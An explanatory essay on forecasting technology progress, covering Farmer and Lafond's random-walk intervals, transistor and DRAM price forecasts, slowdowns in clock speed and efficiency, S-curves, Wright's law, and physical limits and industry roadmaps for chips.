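Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs fell at a statistically significant rate. At each possible date they fitted the drift and volatility to the latest five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is a very small sample, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. To combine errors from fast-changing and slow-changing technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated for that forecast.

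Many of these forecasts overlap. Ten-year forecasts made in 1980 and 1981, for example, share nine years of outcomes, so their errors tend to be similar. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate that the formula predicts. Their size depended on θ:

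- With θ = 0, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two, far outside the simulated range. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, a nominal 95 percent interval contains only about 83 percent of outcomes.
- With θ = 0.25, roughly the average of the values estimated from individual technologies, the predictions were still somewhat too small for horizons of up to six years.
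- With θ = 0.63, the predictions matched at nearly all horizons. They were slightly low at one and two years, but within the simulated range.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The match is still informative because one number had to fit 20 horizons. They also compared the whole distribution of errors with Student's *t*. Under θ = 0.63, between 16 and 21 percent of simulated datasets deviated from Student's *t* more than the real data did, depending on how they measured the deviation. Under θ = 0.25, at most about 1 percent did.

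Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes and found that longer windows gave smaller errors. The errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. Farmer and Lafond advise using the longest record available. The data contained structural breaks, but they were not large or common enough to make old data harmful on average. A forecaster who knows of a break in a particular series has a reason not to use the full record.

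At long horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast. The bias was too small to distinguish from chance up to 11 years ahead, but there is evidence of it beyond that, from fewer data. The formula does not correct for this bias, because the interval is symmetrical around the central forecast on the logarithmic scale. In a forecast 20 years ahead, slow progress is therefore probably somewhat more likely than the interval implies.

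There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because long records allow many more forecasts than short ones. The longest record, with 79 yearly values for American milk production, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth, while transistor prices account for 450. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally did not change the overall results, but nine technologies is still a small sample. They also used the full records to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fade, so the test may be somewhat too favourable.

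Farmer and Lafond could not say whether the model correctly describes the process that generates the data. They would be surprised if θ were the same for every technology, given how much drift and volatility vary, but they used a common value because the records were too short to estimate θ reliably for each one. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is also hard to explain. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes correlated, but this can produce a θ of at most about 0.27.

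The higher value may compensate for something else the model leaves out, such as gradual changes in drift. Lafond and colleagues wrote that they included delayed shocks partly to "increase theoretical forecast errors so that they match the empirical forecast errors". It is safest to read 0.63 as a correction that made the intervals wide enough in past forecasts of many technologies. It is weak evidence of how a shock to transistor prices spreads from one year to the next.

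The random walk also has no ceiling, since the same drift continues indefinitely. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method for technologies that follow an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. The method's intervals are also wide. The paper forecasts that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90 percent interval from about 18 to 290.

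### An interval for the price of a transistor

The transistor series in Farmer and Lafond's data has 38 yearly values and appears to come from Moore, who divided the semiconductor industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it shipped. His chart covers the 37 years from 1968 to 2004, so the 38th value is probably for 2005. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* lists the unit as 2005 US dollars, so the series measures the average price per transistor, adjusted for inflation. It ends well before the recent years in which wafer costs have reportedly risen faster than transistor density.

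This price is a poor guide to transistor density. It fell by an average of 39 percent a year, or by half every 1.4 years, while the estimated doubling time for density from 1994 to 2002 was 2.2 years. At those rates, price falls by a factor of 148 over ten years and density rises by a factor of 23. The average price also depends on what customers buy. Moore notes that a transistor in a memory chip costs less than one in a microprocessor, so a shift towards memory lowers the average even if no product gets cheaper. Nagy and colleagues add that a modern transistor may perform quite differently from an early one, which the price per transistor does not show.

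The drift of the series is −0.50 and its volatility is 0.24, with *m* = 37. For a ten-year forecast:

1. The central forecast is a change of 10 × −0.50 = −5 in the logarithm, so the price falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.
2. Without delayed shocks, τ + τ²/*m* = 10 + 2.7 = 12.7. The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.68, and e^1.68 is about 5.3. The 95 percent interval therefore extends a factor of about 5 either way.
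4. With θ = 0.63, the longer formula gives 22.9 in place of 12.7. The standard deviation rises to 1.15 and the factor to about 9.5.

The same steps give the intervals at other horizons.

| Horizon | Central forecast: price falls by | 95% factor either way, θ = 0 | 95% factor either way, θ = 0.63 | 95% interval for the fall, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.65× | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.02× to 2.7× |
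| 5 years | 12× | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.8× to 53× |
| 10 years | 148× | 5.3 | 9.5 | 16× to 1,400× |
| 20 years | 22,000× | 14 | 35 | 630× to 770,000× |

These figures use the normal multiplier. The Student-*t* multiplier of 2.03 would raise the ten-year factor from 9.5 to 10.3. For an 80 percent interval, the multiplier is 1.28 and the ten-year factor is 4.4.

The central forecast is a median, so the price is equally likely to end up above or below it. The average of the possible prices is higher, because the price can rise much further above the median than it can fall below it. With θ = 0.63, the average is about twice the median after 10 years and five times the median after 20. A budget that depends on the expected cost should use the average.

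The intervals also give a range of dates. The central forecast reaches a 148-fold fall in price after ten years. With θ = 0.63, the fast edge of the interval reaches it after about 6.5 years and the slow edge after about 16. The distribution also gives the probability that the price halves less often than every two years over the decade, which would mean a total fall of less than 32-fold. That probability is about 9 percent with θ = 0.63 and under 4 percent with θ = 0.

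The estimate of θ from the transistor series alone is 0.19, which would make the ten-year factor about 7. Farmer and Lafond's reasons for distrusting estimates from single series apply mostly to short series, and the transistor series is one of their longest. But 0.63 gave sound intervals across many technologies, so a forecaster without evidence that transistors are steadier than other technologies should prefer it.

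There is some evidence that they are. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility of 0.40 for a drift of −0.50, but the observed volatility for transistors was 0.24. DRAM, the main type of computer memory, is closer to the line. Its price per bit had a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. With θ = 0.63, its ten-year forecast is a 90-fold fall with a factor of about 36 either way, so the interval runs from a 2.5-fold fall to a fall of about 3,200-fold. The two prices fell at similar average rates, but the memory forecast is far less certain, so a forecaster should estimate the volatility from the same series as the drift.

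## Allowing for a change in the rate of progress

The intervals for transistor prices allow for error in the estimated average rate of progress, but they assume that the rate itself stays the same. Suppose a forecaster makes the ten-year forecast with a drift of −0.50 a year, and prices then start to fall at half that rate. After ten years the forecast is off by 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, so the price is about 12 times as high as predicted. The 95 percent intervals extended a factor of 5.3 either way without delayed shocks and 9.5 with them, so the price would probably end up outside both.

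More data from before the change make the problem worse, because the term for uncertainty in the drift, τ²/*m*, shrinks as the record gets longer. The interval then narrows around a wrong forecast based on the outdated rate.

### Past changes in the rate

The clock speed of processors rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002, doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 270 gigahertz in 2018. In a set of conference slides, Thompson (2020) compared this extrapolation with a real chip from 2018, which had six cores running at 4 gigahertz. The extrapolation was 68 times too high. Even with delayed shocks, a 95 percent interval fitted to the data from 1985 to 2002 would have reached down to 4 gigahertz only if the volatility had been about 0.29, slightly more than the drift.

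Heat caused the break. Under Dennard scaling, voltage has to fall as transistors shrink, but at low voltages they no longer switch off fully and current leaks through them. Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed, by splitting each instruction into shorter steps. Chips therefore used more and more power until they approached 130 watts, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives as the physical limit for air cooling. Speed on standard benchmarks then grew more slowly in each period that Thompson lists.

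| Period | Yearly growth in processor performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 18 years |

The size of the slowdown depends on the benchmark. Byrne and colleagues, for example, found growth of 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University attribute the first drop to the power limit, the second to the difficulty of finding work that can be done in parallel, and the last to slower transistor scaling.

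Few people in the industry predicted the timing of the slowdown. In February 2002 the New York Times published *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002). The industry's shared roadmap already allowed for some slowing, but it still projected 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002). Only in 2007 did the industry cut the roadmap's long-range growth rate for clock speed from 17 percent a year to 8 percent, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online investigation of the roadmaps. Engineers had known about leakage since Dennard's 1974 paper, but they didn't know when it would start to matter or whether someone would find a way around it.

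Energy efficiency also began to improve more slowly, though the change drew less notice. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that computations per kilowatt-hour at full load had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not looked closely at the years after 2000. When he did, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years for those years in the data he had already published. Over a decade, efficiency grows 83-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one.

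A long record can easily hide a slowdown like this. If efficiency doubles every 1.57 years for 54 years and every 2.6 years for the next nine, the average doubling time over the whole record is 1.66 years, close to the original 1.57. Koomey's slower rate also matched new data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly.

Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD argued in a 2016 article in Electronic Design that most computers are idle most of the time, so efficiency in typical use matters more than efficiency at full load. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook processors still doubled every 1.7 years. This gain came largely from cutting the power wasted by idle parts, and they expected it to run out as idle power approached zero. A forecast for hardware that runs near full load should use the slower rate.

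The price of DRAM fell by an average of 36 percent a year from 1957 to 2018 but by only 15 percent a year from 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*. The time for a tenfold fall lengthened from about 5 years to 14. A second dataset shows a similar slowdown, from 33 percent a year to 12, though the two may share sources. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) report in *the memory wall* that growth in DRAM density also slowed, from 100-fold a decade to only twofold in the latest decade.

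The random-walk interval would have covered this slowdown for ten years. The ten-year forecast from Farmer and Lafond's DRAM series was a 90-fold fall in price, with a 95 percent interval that started at a 2.5-fold fall. At 15 percent a year, the price falls about 5-fold in ten years, which is inside the interval. Without the correction for delayed shocks, the interval would have started at about a 6-fold fall and excluded this outcome. After 20 years at the slower rate, the price would be at the edge of the wider interval. The correction therefore covers a moderate change in drift for a decade or so, whatever the original reason for it.

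Progress can also speed up. The industry's 1994 roadmap projected that the smallest features would shrink by 30 percent every three years, but Kahng's slides show that manufacturers did this every two years.

### Growth in waves

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for changes of rate in transistor density. For each year from 1959 to 2013 they took the densest chip from Fairchild or, later, Intel. They first fitted two exponential phases and found that density doubled every 17 months until about 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. They found shorter doubling times for transistors per chip, 14 and 25 months, because chips also grew, doubling in area every 8.3 years. The figures are consistent, since doubling density every 33 months and area every 8.3 years doubles the number of transistors per chip every 25 months.

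All the densities after 1999 lay above the fitted line, so Burg and Ausubel tried S-curves, which eventually level off. Two S-curves in sequence fitted better than the exponential phases, and six fitted better still, even on a score that penalises extra parameters. In each of the six, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three.

Burg and Ausubel's test is good evidence against temporary deviations around a two-phase trend, but weak evidence for regular waves. Their six S-curves have 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly points. They found their starting values with an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it could pick out pauses that were due to chance. They also did not compare the waves with a random walk with drift, which also stays on one side of a fitted line for long periods.

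If the waves are real, they affect forecasts most when the record is short. Tenfold growth every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, the same as in the exponential model, so the two models give similar long-run forecasts. But a forecaster who fits only a steep stretch gets a doubling time of 1.8 years, and one who fits only a pause finds almost no growth.

### Shorter windows and wandering drift

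The simplest way to allow for a break is to discard the earlier data, but this makes the estimated drift less precise. For a ten-year forecast without delayed shocks, cutting the record from 37 yearly changes to 10 makes the 95 percent interval about 40 percent wider on the logarithmic scale, including the Student-*t* correction.

Suppose the drift changed *w* years ago in a record of *m* yearly changes. Keeping the old data pulls the estimate towards the old rate, while discarding them leaves fewer changes to average. Setting the two expected squared errors equal gives the point at which discarding starts to help:

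change in drift = *K* × √(1/*w* + 1/(*m* − *w*))

With a volatility *K* of 0.24, 37 changes and a break ten years ago, the threshold is 0.09. An increase in the halving time of transistor prices from 1.4 to 1.7 years would be enough. But the rule refers to the true change, and the forecaster sees only an estimate. Even if the drift never changed, the estimated change would exceed the threshold about a third of the time. It is safer to require an estimate of at least twice the threshold, or an independent reason such as the power limit. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave smaller errors on average, which is another reason not to discard data too readily.

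A forecaster who expects more changes can let the drift follow its own random walk:

μ(*t*) = μ(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

Here *u*(*t*) is a random step with a standard deviation of *q*. A step in the first year of the forecast changes the growth in all τ years, a step in the second year changes τ − 1 of them, and so on. Together the steps add *q*²(1² + 2² + … + τ²) to the variance of the forecast error. At long horizons this is about *q*²τ³/3, so the standard deviation of this part of the error grows with τ to the power 1.5. Doubling the horizon multiplies that standard deviation by about 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for ordinary shocks.

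Old data also become less useful, because the drift has moved since then. If the forecaster averages the latest *w* changes, the full variance without delayed shocks is

variance = *K*²τ + τ²[*K*²/*w* + *q*²(*w* − 1)(2*w* − 1)/(6*w*)] + *q*²τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

The best window is about 1.7*K*/*q* years long. When *q* is zero, the drift is constant and the best window is the full record, which gives the earlier formula.

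Past breaks give a rough estimate of *q*. The drift of energy efficiency fell by about 0.17 once in roughly 70 years. Yearly steps with a standard deviation (*q*) of 0.02 would produce the same total variance over that time. The DRAM break gives a *q* of about 0.04. The table uses *q* = 0.03 and the volatility of transistor prices. With these values, the best window is 14 years.

| Horizon | 95% factor either way, fixed drift, θ = 0 | Fixed drift, θ = 0.63 | Wandering drift, θ = 0 |
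|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 5.3 | 9.5 | 13 |
| 20 years | 14 | 35 | 170 |

At five years, delayed shocks and a wandering drift widen the interval by about the same amount. By 20 years, the wandering drift makes the range too wide to be much help in planning. The range may also be wider than it should be, since people discuss energy efficiency and DRAM precisely because their rates of progress changed. In Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies, errors grew with the horizon about as fast as a fixed drift implies. Those tests included few 20-year forecasts, so they are weaker evidence against a strongly wandering drift at that horizon than at ten years. A forecaster should not simply add both corrections, because the high value of θ may already account for past changes in drift.

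### Explicit break dates

A model with explicit break dates, like Burg and Ausubel's two exponential phases, suits a series with one large break and a known cause. But the forecaster usually picks the date after seeing the data, and a search over all possible dates will often find an apparent break in a random walk. The model also doesn't account for another break unless the forecaster adds a probability for one.

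For example, suppose a quantity doubles every two years and has a 3 percent chance each year of slowing permanently to a three-year doubling time. The chance of a slowdown within 20 years is 46 percent. If the slowdown comes after 10 years, the quantity grows about 320-fold over the 20 years instead of 1,024-fold. Allowing for a slowdown makes the forecast interval wider on the slow side, which fits Farmer and Lafond's evidence that progress at long horizons tended to fall short of forecasts. The 3 percent is a judgement, because no single series has enough breaks to estimate it well.

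### S-curves and their ceilings

An S-curve allows for a slowdown that has not started yet. The usual form is the logistic curve:

*Y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged. Early data therefore cannot distinguish a low ceiling reached soon from a high ceiling reached later.

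Suppose a quantity now doubles about every two years, and its ceiling is either 100 or 1,000 times its current level. Its growth rate is now 1 percent below the initial rate under the lower ceiling and 0.1 percent below it under the higher one, so the doubling times are 2.02 and 2.002 years. Nobody could distinguish these doubling times using any realistic record. Yet after 20 years the quantity will have grown about 91-fold under the lower ceiling and about 510-fold under the higher one.

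Simulations give the same result. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an "extremely wide" confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop around the middle of the curve. The review *Forecasting* (2020) adds that fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that noisier data make the underestimate worse. Some forecasters it cites do not trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

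A narrow confidence interval for the ceiling doesn't make a forecast reliable, because the interval assumes that the logistic shape is right. If the early data carry no information about the ceiling, choosing that shape gives only "spurious certainty", as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) puts it. Burg and Ausubel's second wave had a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, with a confidence interval from about 9 to 11 million. Apple's A14 reached 134 million in 2020. Burg and Ausubel expected growth to resume after that wave, so the A14 doesn't refute their model, but it shows that density can exceed the ceiling of a single wave. They also fitted a further S-curve through the midpoints of their six waves and projected one or two more waves before density levels off. They call this a "speculative leap", and a ceiling fitted to six points deserves little weight. An S-curve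 is more useful when evidence from outside the series, such as atomic-scale limits, fixes the ceiling.

### What drives the trend

All these models treat progress as a function of time, but time does not improve chips. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, and others have since found the same pattern in many industries. Wright's law is

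ln(cost) = constant + ω × ln(cumulative production)

Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.85 for transistors, so the price falls 44 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. For DRAM, the price falls 38 percent per doubling.

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law and a time trend make identical forecasts. For transistors, it grew by 0.58 a year on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the Wright's law exponent of −0.85 gives −0.49, almost the same as the drift of −0.50. Annual production fluctuates, but adding it up over many years smooths out the fluctuations. Cumulative production therefore explained little of the year-to-year variation in transistor prices, and including it reduced the volatility only from 0.24 to 0.23.

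Lafond and colleagues tested both methods on 51 technologies. When one forecast was too high or too low, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better, but it had the advantage of using the true future production. So past data give little reason to prefer either method while production grows steadily.

Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the industry keeps making transistors at today's rate, cumulative production after ten years is about 9 times as high as now, instead of about 340 times. Wright's law then implies roughly a 6-fold fall in price, while the time trend still gives a 148-fold fall. A surge in production has a smaller effect. If output doubles at once and then grows at its old rate, cumulative production eventually becomes twice what it would have been and the price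 44 percent lower, a fall that normally takes about 14 months.

These calculations assume that production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs probably also raise production, since cheaper chips attract more buyers, and if so, both effects are smaller. Lafond and colleagues cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience did not grow exponentially. More spending on chips may not produce proportionally more chips, because in a shortage part of the money only raises prices.

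Research effort is another possible driver. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of between 6 and 7 percent a year over roughly 45 years. An article from Equitable Growth objects to treating constant exponential growth as the natural baseline. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but a forecaster still has to ask whether the number of researchers will keep growing.

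In a simple model, progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and each doubling of density lowers their productivity by the same percentage. An 18-fold decline in productivity over 22 or 23 doublings means a drop of about 12 percent per doubling. If the number of researchers stays constant from now on, the doubling time lengthens from 2 years to about 3.3 after a decade and 4.6 after two. Density then grows about 86-fold in 20 years, compared with 1,024-fold if the doubling time stayed at 2 years. If the industry instead doubled its research staff at once, the doubling time would halve at first, but the gain in speed would fade as further doublings became harder. The model probably overstates the initial gain, because some new researchers would duplicate one another's work.

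Extending Moore's law in a straight line therefore assumes that production and research will keep growing exponentially. A stall in spending is a good reason to lower the central forecast as well as widen the interval. A surge justifies a smaller upward adjustment. Burg and Ausubel thought that demand from AI might pay for the next wave of miniaturization, but extra money must first fund research or new production.

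### Failed predictions of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In 1988 Erich Bloch, a former IBM engineer who was then head of the US National Science Foundation, expected it to stop when transistors shrank to a quarter of a micron. The industry passed that size about a decade later, according to an article from Tufts University. The 1998 paper *The Revolution Yet to Happen* gave 2010 as the date when density gains were predicted to decline or end. The 1999 industry roadmap warned of a "100 nm wall" by 2005, and the 2001 edition changed the date to 2003. Asked about the roadmaps years later, Robert Dennard replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". In 2003, *Why Quantum Information Processing* predicted that the cost of factories would become a serious obstacle by about 2010 and that transistors would be down to a single impurity atom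 by about 2020. Transistor counts kept growing past all these dates.

This history is a good reason to distrust a forecast that density will stop increasing at a particular date because engineers have no solution yet. Engineers rarely have solutions for chips several generations away. Moore said he could never see more than the next couple of generations before some kind of wall, but that "those walls keep receding".

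The failed predictions that Moore's law would end are a poor reason to expect the old rate to continue. They were mostly about whether transistors could keep shrinking, and over the same years clock speeds stopped rising, energy efficiency improved more slowly and memory prices fell more slowly. Even the predicted barrier at 100 nanometres was partly real. The roadmap listed leakage among the obstacles, and although manufacturers found new materials that let transistors keep shrinking, leakage helped to end the rise in clock speeds.

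The failed predictions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same run of progress proved them all wrong, much as overlapping forecasts share the same outcomes. Writers like to retell these failures, but nobody collects correct warnings about memory prices under the heading of Moore's law. Optimistic predictions failed too, such as the roadmap's 28.8 gigahertz.

In the interview where he spoke of receding walls, quoted in Physics World, Moore said he did not see how the industry would ever get around two limits, the speed of light and the size of atoms.

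## Using physical limits and industry roadmaps

Transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom, but forecasters can learn almost nothing from past progress about where the trend will stop. They can get that information from physics or from the chip industry's published plans. Both require care, because different parts of a transistor reach their limits at different sizes, and the dates in the plans tend to slip.

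The simplest way to add a limit is to extend the trend until it reaches the limit and hold it there. If a dimension now measures *s*, halves every *h* years and cannot go below *L*, it stops shrinking after

years until the limit = *h* × log₂(*s* / *L*)

With a starting size of 5 nanometres, a halving time of 4.8 years and a limit of 1.5 nanometres, for example, shrinking ends after 8.3 years. If the limit is 3 nanometres instead, shrinking ends one halving time earlier, after 3.5 years. If the limit is 1.5 nanometres but the halving time is 7 years, it ends after 12 years. A forecaster who is unsure of the limit can draw many values from a probability distribution and calculate an end date for each.

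### Epoch AI's capped forecast of GPU speed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, applied this method to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It measured peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and left out tensor cores, the units that speed up the matrix multiplications in AI. From 21 candidate variables it kept the number of cores and the "process size", which is the node name read as a length in nanometres. Together they explained 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed:

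log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores at a fixed process size makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.3 times as fast. Cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8, which together doubled the speed of an average GPU about every 2.4 years. Epoch AI warns against treating the two speedups as causal effects, since core counts rose largely because transistors shrank.

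To simulate the fastest GPUs, Epoch AI repeated these steps 1,000 times:

1. Extend the trend in the smallest process sizes, and one of four trends in the highest core counts.
2. Draw a limit for process size. The distribution has a median of 1.5 nanometres, and 90 percent of it lies between about 0.9 and 2.8.
3. Draw a minimum number of transistors per core, with a median of about 1.3 million. The lowest number in the data was 600,000.
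4. Stop the shrinking at the first limit, and let the number of cores grow until it reaches the second.
5. Convert process size and cores into speed with the equation above.

In each simulated path, performance growth therefore slows when only the number of cores is still rising, and later stops. The median date was 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the stop. Epoch AI forecast that the fastest GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

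This range is too narrow. When Epoch AI ran the same simulation for the median GPU, speed levelled off between 2032 and 2044, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. As Epoch AI acknowledged, the fastest GPUs can't level off at a lower speed than ordinary ones. It trusted the forecast for the fastest GPUs more, but the choice of trend line evidently affects the forecast as much as the limits do.

Epoch AI also converted the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. That appears to be a mistake. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so a GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in that time. At a price of $10,000, this is 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so a forecast of AI training that used the published figure would be too optimistic by a factor of 10,000.

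### The forecast's score so far

Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU at 130 trillion FLOP/s (1.3 × 10¹⁴) in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. That is already above the lower end of the plateau. But Rubin combines two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, while Epoch AI assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size. Each die contributes 65 trillion FLOP/s, which is below the plateau's lower end.

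Neither figure tests the main claim, that growth will stop. In Epoch AI's trend, the speed of the fastest GPUs doubles every 2.7 years. Starting from Rubin's speed in 2026, GPUs would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2034 at that rate, so the upper end of the range will probably remain untested until then. Manufacturers could also pass that speed by joining more dies together, which would be weak evidence about whether transistors had stopped shrinking.

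The forecast was not an upper limit on AI computing. With tensor cores, Rubin is rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, about 31 times its ordinary 32-bit speed and four times the top of Epoch AI's range.

### Node names against real dimensions

A more serious weakness is the use of node names as lengths. Epoch AI called process size "a made-up term" but found that it had tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor closely in the past. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a shared industry plan, expected the two to separate. These figures come from IRDS's *Lithography* (2020):

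| Year | Node label | Gate length (nm) | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5" | 18 | 48 | 15 |
| 2022 | "3" | 16 | 45 | 12 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 14 | 42 | 10 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | 12 | 38 | 8 |

Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next. Their product falls from 1,440 square nanometres in 2020 to 640 in 2028, which implies a 2.25-fold rise in density. If the node labels were actual lengths, density would rise 11-fold over the same period.

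The limits that Epoch AI collected also refer to different parts of a transistor, including 0.7 nanometres for the width of a silicon fin, 1.3 for the thickness of an insulating layer and 3 for the length of a gate. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projected that gate length would stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres, because a shorter gate has less control over the current and lets more of it leak. Gate pitch would stop shrinking at 38 nanometres, because each transistor also needs about 14 nanometres for its electrical contact. The roadmap projected that ordinary shrinking would slow and level off around 2028, with no room left to shrink the layout after 2031.

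Epoch AI's median date of 2030 for the first kink falls inside that period, but partly because two errors offset each other. The node names shrink too fast, but the 1.5-nanometre limit is far smaller than the dimensions at which the roadmap stops. A better version would use measured transistor density and a limit derived from real pitches.

### How much room stacking leaves

Epoch AI did not model 3D designs, which stack transistors on top of one another. It cited a 2021 essay by the blogger Veedrac, who argued that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. The higher figure depends on stacking layers without losing much space to wiring and power. At one doubling every three years, a 20- to 100-fold rise would take 13 to 20 years.

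Roadmaps include a lot of stacking. IRDS's *Lithography* (2022) lists two tiers of circuits in 2031, four in 2034 and six in 2037. From 2022 to 2028, the planned pitches alone raise density by a factor of 1.7. From 2028 to 2037, the pitches barely change, but the extra tiers raise the number of transistors per unit area by a factor of up to 6.6, which is a doubling every 3.3 years. Flash memory makers have already switched from shrinking cells to stacking them, and by 2020 they were selling chips with 96 layers.

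Logic is harder to stack than flash. Flash makers can etch one hole through many identical layers at once, while each tier of logic needs its own transistors and wiring. This adds manufacturing steps, and a defect in any of them can ruin the chip. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) estimates that stacking will require the defect rate per patterning step to fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than it has been falling. If a second tier costs as much as the first, density doubles but the cost per transistor stays the same.

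Heat may be a tighter limit than size. IRDS projected that chip area for a given design would fall by 28 percent per node from 2020 to 2034, making density about 5 times as high after five steps. But the energy used each time a transistor switches would fall by only 11 percent per node, or 44 percent in total. If a chip can't give off more heat per square millimetre, it can perform only about 1.8 times as many switching operations per second in the same area. The roadmap therefore projects that average processor frequency at constant power density will fall from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 0.8 gigahertz in 2034.

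Manufacturers can spread the heat by putting more silicon in a package. An Intel speaker expected a trillion transistors in one packaged product by 2030, according to SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions* (2024), but the buyer also pays for the additional silicon. Veedrac's argument is a good reason not to set a low limit on transistors per square millimetre, but a much weaker reason to expect speed per watt or per dollar to keep growing at the old rate. A forecast therefore needs separate limits for transistor density, speed per watt and speed per dollar.

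### Who writes the roadmaps

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was the industry's shared plan until its last edition, in 2015. The IRDS, run by the engineering society IEEE, succeeded it and looks 15 years ahead. The people who write it come from chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, universities and research institutes. The 2020 team for logic and memory, for example, had a chair from Huawei and members from TSMC, Samsung, IBM and Micron. This team sets the dimensions that future chips should have. A second team, made up of patterning specialists, then polls its members on how and when manufacturers could print chips with those dimensions.

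The roadmap therefore starts from the industry's goals. The IRDS targets for each new node, every two to three years, are to cut chip area by more than 30 percent, keep the increase in wafer cost below 30 percent and make each chip 15 percent cheaper. If area fell by exactly 30 percent and wafer cost rose by exactly 30 percent, a chip would cost 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 times as much as before, a saving of only 9 percent. To save 15 percent at that wafer cost, chip area would have to shrink by about 35 percent.

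Imec, a Belgian research organisation, publishes a roadmap of the technologies it plans to develop with companies such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the equipment maker ASML. It depends on those companies for joint research, so it has a reason to show them a full and fairly ambitious schedule. Like Moore's law, a shared schedule can help bring about the progress it predicts, but only if the technology is ready in time.

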